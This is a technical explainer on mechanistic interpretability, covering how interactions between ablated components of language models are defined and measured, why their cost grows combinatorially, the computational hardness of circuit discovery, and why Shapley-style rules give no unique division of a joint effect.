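# Limits on measuring interactions between components of large models

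## What is an interaction between two components of a model?

Two components of a model interact when switching off both changes the output by more, or by less, than the two separate changes added together. Switching off a component and measuring how much the output changes is a basic experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying its internal mechanisms as well as its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. If the output changes a lot, the component presumably mattered. This inference holds as long as every component contributes independently of the others, but often they don't. One component may matter only while another is working, or only after another has failed. Scores for single components can then be badly misleading, and getting a more accurate picture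 requires testing combinations, of which a large model has an astronomical number.

### Components, ablation and the metric

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one) in its input. Its attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers compute something from the current numbers and add the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP layers transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into logits, which are raw scores, one for each token that might come next. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron inside an MLP layer,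 or a learned feature (a pattern in the numbers that an auxiliary network has picked out).

Ablating a component means overwriting its output while the model runs. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over a set of prompts, or its output on one other prompt, and each choice is a different experiment. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, so they used averages. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues that both zeros and averages take the network too far from any state that a real prompt would produce, and so favours values from another prompt.

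Activation patching replaces a component's outputs with its outputs on another prompt. It uses a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from it in some chosen respect. Noising puts values from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt to find which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into a run on the corrupted prompt to find which replacements restore it. Either method takes three passes through the model, one on each prompt and one with the replacement in place (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the choice of corrupted prompt with "The Colosseum is in". Changing the Colosseum to the Louvre reveals the components that handle the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian reveals those that track the language.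 Patching does not reveal components that treat both prompts alike.

The metric is the number the researcher reads from the output, usually the difference between the logits of two answers. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda favour this metric because components add to the stream and the logit difference is close to linear in the stream. A component that always adds 1 to the logit difference scores 1, whatever the other components do. But adding 2 to a logit can raise an answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Two components whose effects on the logits simply add would therefore seem to interact if the metric were a probability, so part of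 any measured interaction can come from the choice of metric.

### The definition, with an example

Fix the prompts, the replacement values and the metric. For any set S of components, let v(S) be the metric when the researcher keeps the components in S and ablates all the others. One such choice of what to keep and what to remove is a mask, and v gives a number for every mask. The ablation effect Δ(C) is the drop in the metric on ablating the set C with everything else intact. If N is the set of all components, then Δ(C) = v(N) − v(N without C). The pairwise interaction between components i and j is the part of their joint effect that the single effects leave unexplained:

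I(i,j) = Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

Suppose a model's metric is 3.0 with components A and B both in place, 2.8 without A, 2.7 without B and 0.5 without either. The drops in the metric are then Δ(A) = 0.2, Δ(B) = 0.3 and Δ(A,B) = 2.5, so the interaction is I(A,B) = 2.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 2.0. A researcher who ablated components one at a time would rank both near the bottom in importance and would expect removing the pair to lower the metric by 0.5, when it actually lowers it by 2.5. The remaining 2.0 is an effect of the pair, and there is no single correct way to divide it between A and B.

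The same 2.0 also measures how much the effect of removing A depends on whether B is present. Removing A has an effect of 0.2 when B is present and 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2 when B has been removed. The interaction is the difference between these two effects. Removing B gives the same difference, since its effect is 0.3 when A is present and 2.3 when A has been removed.

Pairs are not always enough. Imagine three components that do the same job, any one of which suffices. Removing one costs nothing, removing any two costs nothing, and removing all three costs 2.5. Every single effect and every pairwise interaction is zero, and the whole effect sits in a term of order three, the order being the number of components in the interaction. The general definition works by inclusion and exclusion. For a set T with |T| members,

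I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Δ(R), summed over all subsets R of T,

with Δ of the empty set equal to zero. For a pair this is the formula above. For a triple it is the effect of ablating all three, minus the effects of the three pairs, plus the effects of the three single components. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the terms add back up exactly: the effect of ablating any set is the sum of its members' single effects and of the interactions of all its subsets with two or more members.

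Papers use different sign conventions for interactions. The "cross-interaction" of Vaidvanathan and colleagues has the same sign as I, while their "mediated interaction", which compares a component with everything that bypasses it, has the opposite sign. A researcher who starts from the model without A and B and measures what each restored component adds will get −2.0 from the four values in the example.

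### Redundancy and serial dependence

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two simple arrangements that produce large interactions, named after logic gates. Under redundancy, or OR, either component is enough for the behaviour. Under serial dependence, or AND, the behaviour needs both, for instance because a later head uses what an earlier head added to the residual stream. The table compares ideal versions of both arrangements with a pair whose effects add, and with A and B. In every row, the metric is 3.0 for the intact model and 0.5 with neither component, and the corrupted prompt disables both components.

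| Arrangement | Metric without the first | Metric without the second | Drop on noising the first | Gain on denoising the first | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| OR | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| A and B | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 | +2.0 |

In an OR pair, either component is enough to produce the behaviour, so noising one has no effect while the other stays clean, and denoising either one fully restores the behaviour. In an AND pair, both components are needed, so noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising one has no effect while the other stays corrupted. Noising components one at a time therefore misses redundant components, and denoising them one at a time misses dependent ones.

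In each row, the gain on denoising minus the drop on noising equals I. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding relation for a whole transformer, where a component's partner is everything in the stream that bypasses it. Noising and denoising therefore estimate different quantities, and more data will not make their results agree. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat the additive pair as a third gate, called ADDER. They show that both methods recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. They propose running both and comparing the results. Most existing methods rely on noising, so the field is more likely to overlook OR gates, where components are redundant, than AND gates.

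Real components seldom behave exactly like gates. Backups usually compensate for only part of a loss, so noising still shows a reduced effect. The sign of I is also weaker evidence than the gate picture suggests. If one component does harm only while a second is working, their interaction is positive even though neither backs up the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found such pairs among the heads that handle the IOI task.

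An interaction can arise even when components only copy and add. Suppose A adds 1 to the logit difference and B adds another 1 by copying A's output. Ablating A lowers the logit difference by 2, ablating B lowers it by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is 2 − (2 + 1) = −1. If neither component feeds into the other, the interaction has to come from a nonlinear step downstream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between a component and its bypass is zero when everything downstream is affine (linear plus a constant). Otherwise, its size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the corrupted prompt moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the downstream computation curves. A corrupted prompt that closely resembles the clean one will therefore tend to produce small interactions, however the model is wired.

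### The IOI circuit and its backup heads

The standard example in a real model comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, its mean logit difference is 3.56, and it gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and identified 26 of the 144 heads as responsible. A circuit is a subset of components and connections, like this one, that is proposed to carry out a behaviour.

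The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Nine heads of three classes (duplicate token, induction and previous token heads) detect that "John" has occurred before, and where. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence) use this signal to keep three name mover heads from attending to "John", so that they copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Two negative name movers work against the right answer, possibly to limit confident mistakes. Ablating every head outside the circuit leaves 87% of the logit difference. This share is one measure of circuit faithfulness, which is how well a behaviour holds up when only the circuit is left running. The MLP layers were left intact throughout, so the account covers only attention heads.

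The remaining eight heads are why the circuit matters here. To check for missed copies, Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They called the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the knockout "backup name mover heads". They guess that dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, taught the model to tolerate such losses, but they did not test this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, which complicates the label. Some of the other backups do become several times more important once the name movers are gone.

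Even this circuit, which researchers found by hand and with group ablations, is a poor guide to the full model when some combinations of heads are removed. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both and compared the results. Random sets of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

### Estimation error and non-identifiability

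Two kinds of problem make interactions hard to measure, and they need different remedies. Some problems come from finite samples, while others would persist even with infinitely many observations. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces this distinction in econometrics to Koopmans, who made it in 1949. *A general theory of identification* (2020) makes the same distinction, between how one learns from data and what one can learn from it.

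Estimation error is uncertainty that shrinks with more prompts or more masks. A researcher can compute the effect of an ablation exactly for a single pair of prompts, but the effect varies across prompts, and a claim about a behaviour covers many of them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) therefore argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's score is a random quantity, and that its average over a dataset only estimates its average over all relevant prompts. Testing only a sample of the masks adds the same kind of error.

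A quantity is identifiable if the allowed measurements, repeated without limit, determine it uniquely. Suppose a researcher may ablate only one component at a time. Using more prompts gives more precise estimates of the effects of A and B, 0.2 and 0.3, but it cannot determine I(A,B), because the researcher never measures the metric with both components removed. Assumptions can narrow the range of possible values. If the metric cannot fall below zero, and removing a second component never raises it, then the metric without both lies between 0 and 2.7, and the interaction lies between −0.2 and 2.5. Manski calls such a range an identified set, and warns that stronger assumptions make the set narrower but less credible. For example, the assumption that removing a component never helps is doubtful, because ablating either of GPT-2's negative name movers in the intact model raises the logit difference.

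Measuring the double ablation as well solves the problem here, but some questions stay open. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists estimation error and non-identifiability as separate failures of interpretability research. It attributes non-identifiability in ablation studies mainly to overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour. A and B are an example. The metric is 2.7 with A alone and 2.8 with B alone, so each keeps at least 90% of the intact value and could be mistaken for the whole circuit. Even exact measurements under all four possible masks of A and B give a researcher no basis for saying which of the two produces the behaviour.

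## How fast does the number of measurements grow with the number of components?

Components A and B have four masks. Adding a third component doubles the number, because each existing mask now has two versions, one that keeps the new component and one that ablates it. In general, n components have 2^n masks, so the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43.

A researcher who wants only low-order interactions needs far fewer. The number of sets of d components among n is

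C(n,d) = n! / (d! × (n − d)!),

which comes to n(n − 1)/2 for pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 for triples. As long as d is much smaller than n, the count is close to n^d/d!, so a model with twice as many components has about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples. Each set costs one new mask, the one that ablates exactly that set, because different sets share the smaller ablations that inclusion and exclusion also requires. Measuring every interaction up to order d therefore takes 1 + n + C(n,2) + … + C(n,d) masks, and in a large model the last term accounts for nearly all of them.

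### From masks to GPU time

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report how long one measurement takes, so these counts can be converted into time. They studied Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 layers of 32). For each mask, they set the outputs of the ablated heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. This took about 1.7 seconds on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

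Each time in the table is 1.7 seconds multiplied by the number of pairs or triples. GPT-2 small is much smaller and would run faster, so its times are upper estimates. Neurons and learned features usually far outnumber heads, and the last row uses a round number to illustrate how long measuring them would take.

| Components | Number | Pairs | Time for all pairs | Triples | Time for all triples |
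|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 4,560 | 2.2 hours | 142,880 | 2.8 days |
| All heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 4.9 hours | 487,344 | 9.6 days |
| All heads in Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | 10 days | 178,433,024 | 9.6 years |
| Neurons or features (illustrative) | 100,000 | 5.0 × 10^9 | 270 years | 1.7 × 10^14 | 9 million years |

Butler and colleagues worked at the scale of the first row. They ablated heads in three layers at a time and ran 5,000 random masks for each group of layers, which took about 2.5 hours. Measuring each head alone and every pair in those layers would have taken 4,657 masks. They sampled at random because their method fits a formula to the sample and can also detect interactions among three or more heads.

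Batching, which means running several prompts through the GPU at once, will not shrink these times much, because the 1.7 seconds per mask already includes it, with 50 questions per batch. Using more GPUs does shorten the wait, because the masks are independent and can run in parallel. With 100 H100s, all the head pairs in Llama-3.1-8B would take about two and a half hours and all the triples about 35 days, although the total GPU time and cost would stay the same. A researcher can also cut the time per mask by using fewer prompts, which makes the estimate noisier, or by storing the results of the layers before the first ablated head and rerunning only the later ones.

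Each of these savings reduces the computation by a fixed factor, but measuring interactions of a higher order multiplies it. With 1,024 heads there are 341 times as many triples as pairs, and 255 times as many sets of four as triples, so a hundredfold increase in hardware is not enough to go even one order higher. The total number of masks grows even faster. In a year, one H100 taking 1.7 seconds per mask could test every mask of 24 components, and a thousand H100s could test every mask of 34.

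The other ways to reduce the number of measurements change what the researcher measures. Treating a whole layer as one component reduces n but hides what happens inside the layer. Gradient-based attribution methods avoid running a separate ablation for every component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as faster than activation patching but often more approximate.

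### Why the cost is exponential without assumptions

If a researcher knows nothing about v in advance, v could be any table with 2^n entries, and no entry constrains another. With ten components, a researcher could test 1,023 of the 1,024 masks, get a metric of zero every time, and still not know the metric for the last one. The interaction among all ten components is the sum of the metric over all masks, with each value weighted by plus or minus one, so an error of 5 in the untested value causes an error of 5 in the interaction.

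Describing v by effects and interactions still takes 2^n numbers, as many as the full table, because there is one term for each non-empty set of components plus the metric of the intact model. Butler and colleagues likewise conclude that learning v is exponentially hard without assumptions about its structure.

Researchers often assume that no interaction involves more than k components. The number of unknowns is then 1 + n + … + C(n,k), which grows as a power of n instead of exponentially. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) gives a related result for functions that assign a value to every set of items. If the interactions involve at most k items, roughly n^k/ε³ sampled sets are enough to learn which of two sets has the higher value, where ε is the tolerated error. But the assumption can be wrong. For example, a researcher who set k = 2 would miss the entire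 effect of three interchangeable components, which is a three-way interaction.

A real model is not an arbitrary table, because its weights and the prompts determine all 2^n values. The weights also take up far less space than a table of 2^1024 entries. Could an algorithm compute the answer from the weights without trying the masks one by one?

For some questions, exponential growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies when a system can do without one of its inputs and still make the same decision in every case. A researcher with a full table of decisions for n on/off inputs can check this by scanning its 2^n rows. A compact circuit that computes the same decisions is much shorter, but checking whether an input is removable from it is coNP-complete. Two cases that differ only in that input but lead to different decisions prove that the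 input matters. Proving that no such pair exists may require an exponential search, and computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm can always avoid one.

A model's structure can greatly reduce the computation needed for the check. Simas examined a decision tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, but over all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs the minimum was 15. Simas did not have to check every input, because a decision tree divides its inputs into boxes with one prediction each, and comparing the boxes shows whether a set of blocks preserves every prediction. These results are about inputs, not internal components, but they show why having the weights does not by itself remove the need for exponential computation.

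### The hardness of finding circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask the corresponding questions about the inside of a network. They treat each neuron in a multilayer perceptron as a component. A local query is about the network's behaviour on one input or a fixed list of inputs, and a global query is about its behaviour on all possible inputs. The table gives their results for the main queries.

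| Query | What it asks for | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | A set of at most u neurons that reproduces the output on its own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation | A set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | A set of at most k neurons that, when patched from another input, produces that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
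| Necessary circuit | A set of at most k neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | A sufficient circuit, with at least one neuron that it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Efficient" means the running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose own solutions are quick to check. Running a proposed local circuit on the input is enough to check it, for example. The global version is harder because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every possible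 input. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem has this extra layer of difficulty. The difference matters in practice because good solvers exist for NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating local queries into a form these solvers accept.

Measuring one chosen pairwise interaction on one prompt takes four runs of the model, however large the model is, but finding the right set of d components among n by trying every set takes about n^d runs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the ablation query is W[1]-hard when the size of the set is the parameter. Under standard assumptions, this means that no algorithm can solve it in time f(d)·n^c, where f depends only on d and c is a constant. The result holds even with depth as a further parameter, so restricting the problem to shallow networks does not help. For the optimisation versions of the sufficient-circuit, ablation and patching queries,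 no efficient algorithm can always find a set within a fixed distance of the smallest, or arbitrarily close to it in ratio.

The robustness query tests whether a behaviour can survive any loss up to a given size, so it is the query most relevant to the backup heads in the IOI circuit. It is hard to answer in general, but for a single input the computation grows exponentially only with the size of the set being tested. A researcher can therefore test every mask of a small group. The eight backup heads have 256 masks, which would take an afternoon at most, but the same approach is infeasible for all 144 heads.

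### What the easier queries give

The quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. If the components are removed one by one in some order, some removal must break the behaviour, because the full network reproduces it and the empty one does not. The circuit left just before that removal cannot lose the component removed. A binary search can find such a point. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) puts the number of tests at about log n for n components, or around ten for 1,024 heads. The resulting circuit may still contain many components that do nothing.

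Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. The procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the behaviour barely changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

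Hadad and colleagues define a stricter version, a locally minimal circuit, in which removing any single component breaks the behaviour. Their algorithm needs on the order of n² tests, and interactions can still make it miss superfluous components. In one of their toy examples, three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the circuit combines them by exclusive-or (XOR). Two identical values cancel under XOR, so the output is x₂. Removing any one of the three changes the output, so the circuit is locally minimal. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves the output unchanged, and only a test of the pair would show this.

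This problem goes away if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity and prove that, when it holds, a single greedy pass of about n tests finds a circuit from which no set of components can be removed without breaking it. Language models may not have this property. For example, adding one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers to a circuit can push the logit difference below a threshold that the circuit had met. Even with monotonicity, finding the smallest circuit takes a lot of computation, so Hadad and colleagues approximate it by searching for sets of up to three components whose removal breaks the behaviour.

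The total time also depends on how long each test takes. Hadad and colleagues use verification software that proves bounds on a network's output to certify that a circuit matches the network over a continuous range of inputs. On small vision models, the plain greedy algorithm took between 3 and 90 minutes on average to find a certified circuit, while a version that tested only sampled inputs took well under a second. But in the experiments on input changes, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling, depending on the dataset, matched the network over the whole range.

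### Does worst-case hardness apply to trained networks?

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no efficient algorithm can handle every network, and the proofs rely on networks built to encode hard problems. A trained network might be much easier if its internal structure simplifies the search, as Adolfi and colleagues accept. They chose worst-case analysis because researchers know so little about that structure. They think the evidence so far suggests that the search is hard for trained networks too, since existing heuristics often return circuits that are unfaithful, larger than necessary or sensitive to the settings. That evidence is indirect, because a poor heuristic can also fail on an easy problem.

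The theorems also differ from practice in that their proofs treat neurons in multilayer perceptrons as the components and require the circuit to reproduce the output exactly. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results are relevant to transformers, which contain such perceptrons, at least when the search is over neurons. The proofs do not cover a search over 144 attention heads for a circuit that keeps 87% of a logit difference, and Adolfi and colleagues list approximate outputs as an open direction.

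In neuroscience, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) proves that finding a neural circuit's vital neurons, those whose deactivation eliminates a behaviour, is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder than the problems in the table. The proof shows that merely simulating such a circuit is PSPACE-hard. This is not true of a transformer, because one pass through the layers computes its next-token scores.

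*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose output is a sum of smaller networks, each of which takes only a few of the input features. The goal is to find the smallest set of features that, when fixed, guarantees the prediction for any values of the others within a given range. If each small network takes one feature, so that no features interact, the number of verification queries needed grows linearly with the number of features. If each can take several, even up to a fixed limit, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as hard as for an unrestricted network.

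Limiting the order of interactions therefore reduces the number of measurements needed to learn v, but does not make every question about v easy to answer. Refaeli and colleagues obtain a workable algorithm by also assuming that the interactions are sparse and overlap little, or by using a stricter definition of a sufficient set. Their results concern input features and do not carry over directly to circuits, but researchers could test whether interactions between the components of a trained model are sparse and overlap little.

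## Why is there no single correct way to divide an effect among interacting components?

The metric is 3.0 with both A and B kept, 2.7 with only A, 2.8 with only B and 0.5 with neither, so together the two components add 2.5. If they did not interact, A would add the same amount with or without B, and that amount would be its share of the 2.5. But A adds 2.2 without B and only 0.2 with it, and B adds 2.3 without A and 0.3 with it. These four measurements cover every combination of A and B, so no further ablation can determine which of these figures is the right share.

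Suppose components A and B together produce an effect of 2.5. Noising one component at a time gives ablation credits of 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, which add up to 0.5 and leave most of the effect unassigned. Denoising one component at a time gives restoration credits of 2.2 for A and 2.3 for B, which add up to 4.5 and count part of the effect twice. Restoring the components in sequence gives shares that add up to 2.5, but the shares depend on the order. Restoring A first gives A 2.2 and B 0.3, while restoring B first gives A 0.2 and B 2.3. Averaging the two orders gives A 1.2 and B 1.3, and any other weighted average of the two orders also adds up to 2.5.

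A researcher can also leave the effect undivided. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports two numbers for each input feature, a standalone effect and an interaction effect, whose sum is the feature's importance in context. For A these would be 2.2 and −2.0, which sum to 0.2. But ranking a thousand components usually requires one number for each, so the researcher then needs a rule for handling the −2.0.

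### Three expansions of the same four numbers

Any rule for dividing an effect among components combines two choices: how to write v as a sum of terms for single components and for sets, and how much of each set's term to assign to each of its members.

The Möbius expansion starts from the model with everything ablated and adds a term whenever a set of components is complete. The coefficient of a set T is

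m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) v(R), summed over all subsets R of T,

and v(S) is the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S. This is inclusion and exclusion again, applied to the components that stay in place. For A it gives 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2, for B 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3, and for the pair 3.0 − 2.7 − 2.8 + 0.5 = −2.0. The pair's coefficient is negative because A and B together add less than their separate contributions would suggest.

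The Fourier expansion has no starting point and averages over all 2^n masks instead:

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), summed over all masks S,

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all sets T.

The sign, called the parity pattern of T, is +1 for masks that keep an even number of T's members and −1 for masks that keep an odd number. For A, the coefficient is (0.5 + 2.8 − 2.7 − 3.0)/4 = −0.6, which is negative because keeping A raises the metric. For B it is −0.65, and for the pair it is (0.5 − 2.7 − 2.8 + 3.0)/4 = −0.5. The squared coefficients also divide up the variance of the metric over random masks.

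The effects and interactions defined by ablation form a third expansion, which starts from the intact model and subtracts a term for each set of components that have all been ablated.

| Expansion | Constant | A | B | A and B jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation (from the intact model) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Möbius (from the fully ablated model) | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | −2.0 |
| Fourier (averaged over all masks) | 2.25 | −0.6 | −0.65 | −0.5 |

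Each row reproduces all four measurements. With only A kept, for example, the ablation row gives 3.0 − 0.3, the Möbius row 0.5 + 2.2 and the Fourier row 2.25 + 0.6 − 0.65 + 0.5, and all of them come to 2.7. *SPEX* (2025), which introduces a method for finding interactions among the inputs of language models, gives the conversion from Fourier to Möbius coefficients:

m(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

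For A this is −2 × (−0.6 − 0.5) = 2.2, and for the pair it is 4 × (−0.5) = −2.0. Conversely, F(T) is (−1)^|T| times the sum of m(S)/2^|S| over all sets S that contain T.

The expansions contain the same information, but they can make the same model look more or less complicated. Consider the three interchangeable components, any one of which suffices. Apart from the constant, the ablation expansion has one term, a three-way interaction of 2.5. The Möbius expansion has seven: 2.5 for each component, −2.5 for each pair and 2.5 for the triple. The Fourier expansion also has seven, all equal to −0.3125. A claim that a model has no pairwise interactions, or only a few interactions in total, may therefore be true in one expansion and false in another.

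### Passing joint terms on to single components

Four common credit rules differ only in how much of a joint Möbius term they give to each member of the set. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game, gives each member an equal share. The Banzhaf value, also from cooperative game theory, is a component's average effect when every other component is as likely to be kept as ablated. *SPEX* shows that this equals −2F for the single component.

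| Credit rule | Part of a term with t members that each member gets | A | B | Each of three interchangeable components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | None, if t is 2 or more | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Ablation | All of it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/t | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(t−1) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.63 |

For two components, the Shapley and Banzhaf values always agree because both split the pair's interaction term equally. They can differ when there are three. The Shapley credits of the interchangeable components add up to the full effect of 2.5, while the Banzhaf credits add up to 1.9.

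The same choice arises when a researcher reports scores for pairs and the model has interactions among three or more components. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) work through the exclusive-or of three random bits, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. With missing bits filled in at random, the expected output stays at 1/2 until all three bits are known, so the only interaction is a three-way term of +1/2 or −1/2. Three correct calculations give different scores for each pair. The Shapley interaction index assigns half of the three-way term to each pair, which gives ±1/4. The Shapley–Taylor index gives every pair zero if it is computed up to triples, and ±1/6 if it stops at pairs, according to the formula in *SPEX*.

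Aghilar and colleagues conclude that a single signed score per pair cannot separate redundancy from synergy. They propose giving each component three scores instead: its smallest gain in any context, its gain alone minus that minimum, and its largest gain minus its gain alone. Applied to the metric for A, this method gives 0.2, 2.0 and 0, which correctly marks A as mostly redundant. They add that the exclusive-or result shows an exact failure on one small system, not that pair scores fail everywhere.

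### Why the axioms do not settle it

The usual defence of the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with certain desirable properties. For n components, the value of component i is

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! [v(S with i added) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i.

The factorials count the orders of restoring the components in which exactly the members of S come back before i. The value is thus an average over all orders, as with the two orders for A and B. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) lists the four axioms. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the total effect. Symmetry requires equal credit for components that contribute equally in every context. The dummy axiom gives no credit to a component that never changes the metric. Additivity requires a component's credit for the sum of two metrics to equal the sum of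 its credits for each metric.

Only one rule satisfies these axioms. To prove this, we can write v as its constant plus its Möbius terms and treat each term as a separate game, worth m(T) when every member of T is present and zero otherwise. Components outside T never affect this value, so they get no credit by the dummy axiom. The members of T contribute equally, so they get equal shares by symmetry. Those shares add up to m(T) by efficiency, so each member gets m(T)/|T|. By additivity, a component's credit in the whole game is the sum of its credits in the separate games. For A, that is 2.2 − 2.0/2 = 1.2.

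The Shapley value is unique only because it satisfies all four axioms together, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. If any one axiom is dropped, the proof fails and other rules become possible. Ablation credits violate only efficiency. Restoring A before B violates only symmetry. Giving each component 1.25 whatever it does violates only the dummy axiom. Sharing the 2.5 in proportion to the restoration credits, which gives A 1.22 and B 1.28, violates additivity.

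The case for each axiom depends on what the credits are used for. Additivity is convenient because it makes the credits for an average over many prompts equal to the average of the credits for each prompt. Efficiency matters to someone dividing up a total, but not to someone who only wants to know which component is safe to remove. Symmetry is the easiest to dispute. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and proposes averaging only over orders that put causes before their effects. Transformers have such an order, because a head in layer 3 can affect a head in layer 9 but not the reverse. If A were the earlier head, this rule would give it 2.2 and leave B with 0.3. No measurement can show whether this split or the equal one is correct, because both are computed from the same four values of v.

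### The context, the replacement value and the list of components

So far v has been fixed. In practice a researcher chooses it, and both the credits and the interactions change with the choice.

An interaction between two components can depend on the state of a third. Among the three interchangeable components, I(A,B) is zero while C is in place but 2.5 once C is ablated, because A and B are then an OR pair. Even the sign can change. If the metric is 1 when the model keeps an odd number of three components and 0 otherwise, I(A,B) is −2 with C kept, so the pair looks mutually dependent, and +2 with C ablated, so it looks redundant.

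*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives the general rule. When the components in T are present, the joint effect of A and B is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of {A,B} combined with every subset of T. With only C present, that sum is m(A,B) + m(A,B,C), which for the interchangeable components is −2.5 + 2.5 = 0. A pairwise interaction measured in the intact model therefore includes every higher-order term that contains the pair, while a measurement made with some heads already ablated omits the terms involving those heads.

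The division also depends on the value used to replace a component. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the reference value is 0 for both inputs, each gets a Shapley credit of 1/2. If the reference is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the credits are 0 and 1. The same would happen to two components that multiply their outputs. If a researcher replaced both outputs with zero, the interaction would be I = −1, a clear sign that the components depend on each other. If the first component's average output happened to be 1 and the researcher replaced its output with that average, ablating it would change nothing and the interaction would be zero, even though the model is the same.

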